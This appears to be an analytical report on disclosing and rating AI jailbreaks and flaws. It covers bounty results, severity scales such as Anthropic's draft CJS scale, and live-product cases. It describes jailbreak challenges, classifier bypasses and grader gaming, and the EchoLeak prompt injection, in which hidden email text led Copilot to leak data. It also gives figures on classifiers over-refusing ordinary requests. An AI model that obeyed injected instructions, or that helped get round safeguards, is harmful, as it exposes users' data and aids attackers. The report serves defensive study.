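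Some of this difficulty may exist because the field is young. CVE began in 1999, and its companion systems for classifying weaknesses and scoring severity arrived only in the mid-2000s. Several groups have since drawn up lists of AI harms and attacks, and one of these could become the standard. But even with an agreed list, people would still have to decide whether a particular biased answer was a flaw or an ordinary mistake.

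*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposes a more practical plan. It recommends standardised flaw reports, with rules of engagement for researchers, so that vendors can reproduce and triage problems more easily. It also recommends that developers open disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and that shared infrastructure pass each report to everyone it might affect. Researchers can start using a common report form before anyone agrees on what every flaw is, whereas coordinated flaw disclosure depends on developers first publishing a standard that others can hold them to. Longpre's later project, the FLARE-AI reporting form, puts part of the plan into practice.

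### Fixes that lower a failure rate

A good software patch stops the original input from triggering the bug, and developers can add a test to keep the bug from coming back. Cattell and colleagues list retraining, changing the architecture and redefining the model's purpose as possible remedies for a model flaw. None of these is quick, so developers often train a classifier to catch the problem instead.

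Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such fix. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to stop it from looking for them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the product passes blocked requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

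Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block what it calls a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Judging any such fix fairly requires figures for both kinds of error, because a model that refused everything would let nothing harmful through but would be useless. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign one and gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score.

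Whether a 99% block rate is good enough depends on what happens in the remaining 1% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that the responses that get through may not contain enough detail to help a cyberattacker. Its monitoring would also have a hundred chances to detect the attack. But the 99% figure applies to the specific technique that Amazon reported, and a reworded version would need its own test.

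Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, which would mean such repairs can never be complete. The newsletter concludes that jailbreaks are permanent. That seems right, but the proof does not show how long it would take to find a bypass.

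The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies widely between models. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one for either would cost more than $14,200. The attacks combined publicly documented techniques, so an inventive attacker might do better. Even so, the gap suggests that imperfect defences can make an attack far more expensive.

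Spam filters and antivirus programs are the closest parallel in software, since they have always had to balance missed threats against false alarms. Even an ordinary patch can break something that used to work, which is one reason curl's maintainers liked to test a fix for weeks. A classifier is unusual because some harm to legitimate users is part of its design.

Developers and researchers disagree about how long these repairs take. Google has said that fixing content problems needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, dispute this, at least for jailbreaks, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. Anthropic's classifier took less than three weeks, which supports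 their view for narrow, precisely described techniques. Google's estimate looks more realistic when a model gives worse answers to one group of people, because there is no single technique to block.

### One technique, several companies' models

A CVE record is most useful when a vulnerability belongs to a particular product. The curl record, for example, let Red Hat and Ubuntu users determine that they weren't affected.

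A single software flaw can also affect many companies. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging library that Beraud (2024) describes as widely used in Java applications around the world. NIST gave the vulnerability the maximum CVSS score of 10. It caused an emergency at a great many companies at once, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board made it the subject of its first investigation. But each company could at least search its products for the faulty library.

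To learn whether a jailbreak that works on another company's model also works on its own, a company has to run the attack and count the successes, because there is no shared faulty code to search for as there can be with a software bug. The results may differ widely between models. With the same toolkit, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on the other two models. A jailbreak that works on one product is therefore a good reason to test the others, but weak evidence that they will fail.

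When a finder reports a flaw to one company, the other affected companies often never hear of it. Longpre and colleagues observe that recipients of AI flaw reports do not share them by default, so the finder has to contact every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the non-disclosure agreements in the biology programmes leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second company. Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allows this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has arranged for its members to exchange such information, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much they exchange. The companies created this obstacle to sharing by contract and could remove it without any technical advance.

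Mozilla's 0DIN scores a jailbreak partly by how widely it works. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* has four weighted parts: 25% for the share of vendors affected, 15% for the share of models, 30% for how many subjects the technique can be adapted to, and 30% for the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. Its weighted total is 6.95 out of ten. The formula doesn't account for whether an attacker could already get the same information elsewhere, so a jailbreak that reliably produced textbook facts from every model could score very well.

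### What the answer adds to what an attacker already has

CVSS starts with base metrics, which describe qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users' environments, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). For example, a flaw that lets a stranger take over accounts will be just as dangerous next year on an unpatched server.

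The danger of a jailbreak depends much more on the date than that of a software bug, because it can depend entirely on what other tools already offer. If a model explains something that no other available tool can, it may give an attacker a real advantage. A year later, every rival product may offer the same explanation. Conventional security has this problem to a lesser degree, since leaking a document does little harm if it is already public, and CVSS has separate threat metrics for circumstances that change.

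Severity was central to the argument over the Amazon report, which led the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's tests found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. In late June the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the exact severity as contested, and the two sides had no agreed scale for judging it.

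### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of such a scale at the start of July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use its most capable model for cyber defence. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. An assessor scores each one on four axes:

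- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
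- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

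The level from this sum is a minimum. Assessors may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has produced a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and one that produces a harmless database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

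Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity rating depends on its date. In two hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the vulnerability in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, and the jailbreaks receive serious ratings. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same vulnerability. Although the model does the same thing in each case, the third jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

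Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10 because CVSS rates the vulnerability itself, and a server running the old library is as exposed as it ever was. A CJS score can differ because CJS rates how much a jailbroken model helps someone find the vulnerability.

Microsoft's published severity classification for AI systems is closer to CVSS because it rates prompt injection by what happens to the victim, chiefly whether an attacker can take another user's data or act in that user's name. The rating is higher if the victim doesn't have to do anything. This works for a hijacked email assistant but is much less useful for a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the eventual victims may have no connection with the product.

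The Frontier Model Forum later released its own draft, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls strikingly similar to Anthropic's. The Forum's draft uses almost the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. The main difference is that capability gain sets a maximum rating as well as a minimum, so a jailbreak that adds little capability cannot be rated highly just because it is easy and well known. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on the draft in the meantime.

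| Scale | What it rates | How it reaches a result | Result | Does the rating change with time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | A software vulnerability | A formula based on how the attack works and what it damages | 0 to 10 | No |
| Anthropic's CJS draft | A jailbreak that unlocks hacking help | The sum of four scores, which assessors may then raise | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Yes, as other tools improve |
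| Frontier Model Forum draft | A jailbreak that unlocks hacking help | Four scores, with capability gain as floor and ceiling | Low to critical | Yes, as other tools improve |
| 0DIN's jailbreak score | A jailbreak technique, on various subjects | A weighted sum of its spread, adaptability and answer quality | 0 to 10 | Yes, if the set of models or subjects changes |

### Objections to the scale

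Anthropic wrote the scale and would use it to grade flaws in its own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. The rule against lowering a level gives only limited protection, because an assessor who wants a mild rating can score capability gain strictly at the start, and a zero there ends the process.

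The Fable 5 dispute illustrates this concern. Anthropic argued in its defence that other models could do the same things, and under its scale the same comparison can end an assessment. The comparison is still sensible, and other people can check it if they have the prompts and access to the models, but developers usually keep the prompts private.

Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a common way to communicate approximate severity is still worth having. That is a fair answer to people who want precision, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. The stronger defence is that Anthropic has published its criteria and invited criticism of them, whereas researchers in the biology programmes submit their work without seeing how the company will grade it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS project largely for this reason, but would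 add a right of appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

Software vendors grade their own flaws too. curl's maintainers rated the certificate problem themselves, but anyone could read the code and dispute the rating, and someone else supplied the CVSS score. Resilient Cyber proposes something similar for jailbreaks, with a scale run by an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, which may explain his preference for OWASP. Still, a scale that no single developer controls would be easier to trust, whoever ran it.

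Resilient Cyber also objects that the four axes leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. CVSS base scores have a similar gap, and the newsletter reports that CISA has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for US government agencies. The objection is strongest for prompt injection, where the attacker exploits whatever access the victim's agent has. It is weaker when an attacker opens an account and jailbreaks the model directly, because the damage depends on what the attacker does with the answers.

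The moving baseline may be a bigger problem. Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools, so a developer with weak safeguards can lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in everyone else's products. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with known jailbreaks. Each could truthfully say that its own jailbreak gives an attacker nothing he couldn't get from the other model, and both could record CJS-0. The Forum's draft partly addresses this by warning that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or that a developer should ignore it. Assessors could also publish a second score that leaves other jailbroken models out of the comparison, which would at least show when two companies' low scores depended on each other's jailbreaks.

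## Timed and invited challenges: what paid attackers found

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The event was a live trial of coordinated flaw disclosure, the proposal that a developer's own documentation should determine what counts as a flaw, so participants could report anything that contradicted OLMo's documentation. Anthropic opened its bounty for universal jailbreaks the same month, with the much narrower task of getting answers to ten fixed questions.

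Challenges like these are closer to controlled experiments than any other reporting channel is. The organisers choose the target and the test for success, and they know roughly how much effort the attackers put in, so a challenge is somewhat informative even when the attackers find nothing.

### The OLMo trial

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the DEF CON trial from the judges' side. The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims. It described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and claimed that a companion model, WildGuard, would filter out harmful uses. A report had to provide evidence of a problem and show that the problem mattered and contradicted the card.

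Participants needed a set of prompts and responses that pointed to a systematic failure, not just one bad answer. The software logged every prompt and response, so nobody could submit only the model's failures.

A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner UL Research Institutes received 200 reports in two days and paid $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. The paper doesn't include the number of accepted reports. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the participant had shown a single example of a known kind of failure. Many of these participants came from security, where one working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists.

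To keep participants interested, the panel added $50 awards on the first day for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants then found they could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and by evening the panel had stopped paying for those. One security engineer, frustrated first by the high standard of evidence and then by the change in the rules, kept going and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid.

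A policy researcher tested a use that the card's broad claims implied, and showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice. A developer judged against its own promises can resolve a valid report this way, by promising less. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes harm to responsible users much less likely. That seems optimistic, because the model still gave the same advice, and the lawyers in the cases they cite, who filed invented precedents in court, probably hadn't read any documentation.

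While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had mistakenly connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, it triggered an instruction asking OLMo to refuse, instead of returning a refusal itself. Many reports therefore reflected this set-up as much as either model. Participants couldn't have known this, because nobody had told them how the two were connected.

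Judging was hardest when the panel had to decide whether an output was harmful. Sometimes the answer depended on why the user wanted the information. Some content was illegal or taboo in one country and ordinary in another, and a few reports needed specialists to say, for instance, whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Spot checks also found reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and they suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. Few companies selling a general-purpose assistant would accept that advice, but it suggests how much work an open-ended programme creates.

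### Anthropic's 2024 bounty

A fixed list of questions avoids most of these disputes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Anthropic's 2024 round, which is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because Anthropic calibrated it against participants' own accounts of their time.

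The ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To grade the answers, Anthropic put each question to a version of the model without safety training and made a checklist of the key information in its replies. A language model then scored each participant's answers against the checklist. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the model without safety training, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it passed on all ten questions. Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

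None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial success. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant's reports passed on six when combined.

The lack of a winner depended a good deal on the choice of questions. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. Someone might well have won if the list had left out the hardest two or three.

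The grading was also imperfect. Long answers could earn points through length alone, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Participants had found a weakness in the grading, and they had reason to look for one because their pay depended on their scores.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this report as a success because the classifier had worked correctly. That exclusion is reasonable in a test of classifier design, but the distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker. The error was also the kind of discrete, fixable bug that software bounties have long been good at finding.

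The biggest reservation about the 2024 result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A safeguard that refuses that much is much easier to defend against attackers than one people would pay to use.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the company's classifiers. The task was to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. By then Anthropic had built improved classifiers for chemical weapons that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The challenge probably used those or similar ones.

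Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares its title with the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Since 339 people also passed the first level, the participant count seems to exclude everyone who didn't. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

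No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the technique needed substantial changes between questions and required supplying part of the answer in advance. The company paid a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two participants who hadn't met either of the original prize conditions.

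Claude graded the submissions automatically but declined to assess about 1% of them, including 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of all grades, too few to affect the overall results.

The demonstration took about as much work as the 2024 bounty, but only the demonstration produced an accepted universal jailbreak. Its much lower refusal rate is one likely reason. Another is the grader's instant feedback, which Anthropic says made the task easier than a real attack. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have updated them when problems first appeared.

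### Four later classifier systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on paid testing of four later systems, again with eight questions about weapons. Besides universal jailbreaks, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to at least six of the eight questions with half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

The oldest of the four designs, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four were universal, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The results probably come from the bounty round that Anthropic opened in May 2025, which used the same model.

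Anthropic learned from these failures that a classifier could miss harm when it saw only half of an exchange. The company replaced the design with a classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the new system, one of them universal, after 100 hours of work. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper two-stage system, in which a small classifier screens everything and refers suspicious exchanges to a larger one. A further version, the production system, guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in this system and no universal jailbreak, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

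Successful attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that beat the oldest design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This is a good reason to compare a jailbroken answer with an unrestricted one instead of only checking that the model didn't refuse. However, the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers accuracy even less.

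Cunningham and colleagues measure robustness mainly by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, a rate that fell from 0.019 for the oldest system to 0.005 for the production system. The production system's rate rests on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If that system were as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement over the oldest system. It is almost no evidence of improvement over the two-stage system, because at that system's rate testers would have found one or none nearly half the time.

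The rules also changed between rounds. For the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and shifted the rewards from partial successes towards universal ones. Testers who earn less for partial successes may report fewer of them, which would lower the count even if the classifier were no better. There is stronger evidence that the system became more practical. The 2024 prototype was too strict to use, but by the end of 2025 Anthropic had a system that held up about as well in paid testing while refusing one request in 2,000.

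### Fable 5 and OpenAI's biology rounds

Anthropic released much less detail about its test of Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. In the launch announcement's passage on the model's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The passage doesn't give the number of participants, the tasks, the prize money or the standard for a partial success.

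In other tests described in the announcement, outside organisations failed to find a universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another partner tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that testing before launch, including by the company's own staff, had taken thousands of hours in total, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

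OpenAI gave no results from the earlier rounds on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 when it made its biology programme permanent in July 2026. It doubled the top reward, but a company might do so because nobody has won the prize or because it wants better applicants, so it is hard to infer from the increase how the safeguards held up.

The table lists the challenges with reported results. "Universal" means one technique passed on every question, except for Fable 5, where Anthropic describes it as unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities.

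| Challenge | Target | Participants | Effort | Test for success | Result | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON trial, August 2024 | OLMo with the WildGuard filter | 495 | 200 reports in two days | Evidence of a significant departure from the model card | Model card revised; number of accepted reports not stated | $7,400 |
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active | About 4,720 hours, 113 reports | Ten answers at half the unrestricted detail | No universal jailbreak; nine reports passed on more than six questions | $95,000 |
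| Anthropic demonstration, February 2025 | Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Eight detailed answers | Four passed, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Later round, separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 695,000 queries | Eight answers at half detail | 4 universal, among 13 high-risk | Not stated |
| Later round, combined classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 226,000 queries | Same | 1 universal, among 2 high-risk | Not stated |
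| Later round, two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 569,000 queries | Same | No universal, 5 high-risk | Not stated |
| Later round, production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | Same | No universal, 1 high-risk | Not stated |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Not stated | Over 1,000 hours | Universal jailbreak | None | Not stated |

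The query counts for the later rounds leave out people whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked. Anthropic suspected that some of these people were using their free access for other work.

### What it means when nobody succeeds

As a starting point, suppose every attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after *n* failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 113 reports in Anthropic's 2024 bounty, the limit is about 2.7% per report.

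The same rule applies to hours. The Fable 5 test found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate higher than one per 333 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach 333 hours in just over four days. The 2024 bounty sets a stronger limit of about one per 1,570 hours, but the system it tested refused 44% of its traffic.

Participants in the February 2025 demonstration found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's safeguards were no stronger and its testers no better, a 1,000-hour bounty would still have found none about three times in four. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single success and the two tests covered different subjects. Still, the bounty result alone gives little reason to think that Fable 5 is harder to break than the earlier system, which was broken within a week. The tests by outside organisations add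 to the case, but Anthropic has published too little about them to say by how much.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't. People learn from their failures and may share ideas with each other. In the demonstration, all four complete passes came in the last two days of seven, so if Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported that nobody had passed. If each pass had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of all four coming that late would be under 1%. Participants had to clear seven levels before reaching the eighth, so we would expect people who were learning to succeed late.

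The limit also applies only to people like those who took part. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage system sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, which puts their success rate below about five in a million. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer worried about a well-funded group should give more weight to the experts' results.

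Pay also affects the results. The 2024 bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work and the demonstration about $15, with all the demonstration's money going to four winners. A skilled tester stuck on the third question has good reason to stop, and the results don't account for the hours that tester might otherwise have spent. In 2024, participants also earned full credit for an answer with half the detail, so they had no reason to improve one that had already passed. Anthropic later added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail. A challenge also counts only reported jailbreaks, so someone who finds one and keeps it for private use looks the same as someone who failed.

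Other features of these challenges make a null result more impressive. Participants can fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, and in 2024 Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. An ordinary attacker isn't told how answers are graded and risks drawing attention with every blocked request. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. To test whether this works, organizers would have to leave the monitoring on and record how often the company noticed a successful attacker in time. None of the published results includes that figure.

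### 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks

Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN published an apparently contradictory result four days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding numbers for its predecessors were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Claude Opus 4.7.

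The two companies were counting different things. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak and said that narrower ones existed for every safeguard in the industry. Hall doesn't explain what 0DIN counts as a working jailbreak. The post gives no pass mark, list of subjects or catalogue size, so readers can't tell whether 11 is a large or tiny share of what 0DIN tried.

Hall also doesn't say whether 0DIN checked which model produced the answers. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, the model on which 91 of 0DIN's jailbreaks worked. Users see a notice when this happens, but an automated test could miss it and record an answer from Opus 4.8 as a failure of Fable 5.

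A similar question came up when the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the posted outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The company said a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Coaxing the model to continue after it has refused doesn't count, because the classifiers work separately from the model. This definition suits Anthropic, since it excludes most of what people post online. It makes sense for catastrophic risks, but a business whose customers use Fable 5 may care about any refusal a user can talk the model out of.

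0DIN has a commercial interest too. It sells a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks, and the post advertises it, so a finding that every new model has known vulnerabilities helps sales. The fall from 130 to 11 helps sales less, and Hall credits Anthropic for it, which makes the numbers somewhat more believable.

Even so, the fall may exaggerate the improvement. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut testing short, while researchers had longer to test the older models. Some techniques may also be in the catalogue because they worked on those older models. A new model would then do better against the catalogue simply because nobody had yet designed attacks aimed at that model.

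The partner test, in which 30 public techniques all failed, is harder to reconcile with 0DIN's result. That test covered only one-message requests about cyberattacks, where Fable 5's classifiers are meant to be strict, and 0DIN's 11 successes may have involved other subjects or longer conversations. 0DIN could explain the difference by publishing the subject, pass mark and responding model for each success, without releasing the prompts.

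## Cases reported in live products, and how vendors responded

People who report flaws in live products choose where to look, whereas participants in an invited challenge attack the target the company gives them. The flaws they find in live products are often outside the model itself. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 fall into four classes: conventional flaws in the software around a model, exposure of other people's data, prompt injection, and bypasses of content safeguards. The classes overlap, since a conventional flaw can also expose somebody's data.

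### A way into OpenAI through its forum

Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, gained access to an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository while taking part in OpenAI's bounty programme. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* relays the details from the Wall Street Journal. The flaw was in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's community forum. It let the researchers obtain authentication tokens, which prove to a service that a user has logged in. These tokens also worked for ChatGPT and for GitHub, where OpenAI keeps code.

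A malicious intruder could have read the employee's conversations and OpenAI's source code. Altering the code would have been harder, because a proposed change normally needs someone's approval. The researchers submitted a proposed change to prove they had access, but did not explore sensitive information. OpenAI then reviewed its security and fixed the vulnerabilities. Rai gives no dates for the report or the fix and mentions no payment.

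The demonstration came close to the limits of OpenAI's rules on other people's accounts and data. A cautious finder might have stopped at the forum and reported a problem that looked much less serious.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to find the flaws. Rai takes this as a sign that AI lowers the technical barriers to hacking, but one of Hacktron's founders has over a decade of experience in security engineering, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Rai doesn't name the version of Claude, which would be interesting to know because Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block bug-bounty work.

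### Flaws in tools that connect models to other systems

Alt Security, another security company, also used AI to search for flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that lets AI assistants use outside tools. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that people did the early research by hand, and that the search then took three days with an AI testing tool.

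One flaw, in a server that lets assistants operate Amazon's cloud services, allowed the researchers to bypass some authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed the problem in a bulletin on 27 October 2026, advised users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar, who had reported it. Matthews mentions no payment. Three more flaws, in a tool for working with code repositories, could have exposed source code and login credentials, depending on how a customer had set it up. Another, in the open-source platform Ruflo, could have exposed private networks under certain configurations.

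The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's systems, although the story's headline connects these flaws to the company, which introduced MCP in November 2024. Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, mainly blames how other developers implemented the protocol. Anthropic had given MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Neither organisation can repair a server that someone else wrote, so each maker has to fix its own, and customers who run a copy have to install the update, much as curl's users do. Hen doubts that customers will keep up, because businesses receive more vulnerability warnings than they can act on.

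By late November, vendors had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public. Many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Matthews doesn't say when the company sent those reports, and some may have been only a few weeks old.

### Hidden instructions that leak data or trigger actions

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering a question, it could send confidential material to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before the details were published in June. It said that no customer had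 been affected.

Five months is a long time to leave a critical flaw in a hosted product. The fix may have taken that long partly because the vendor has to catch the hidden text and also close the routes by which data can leave.

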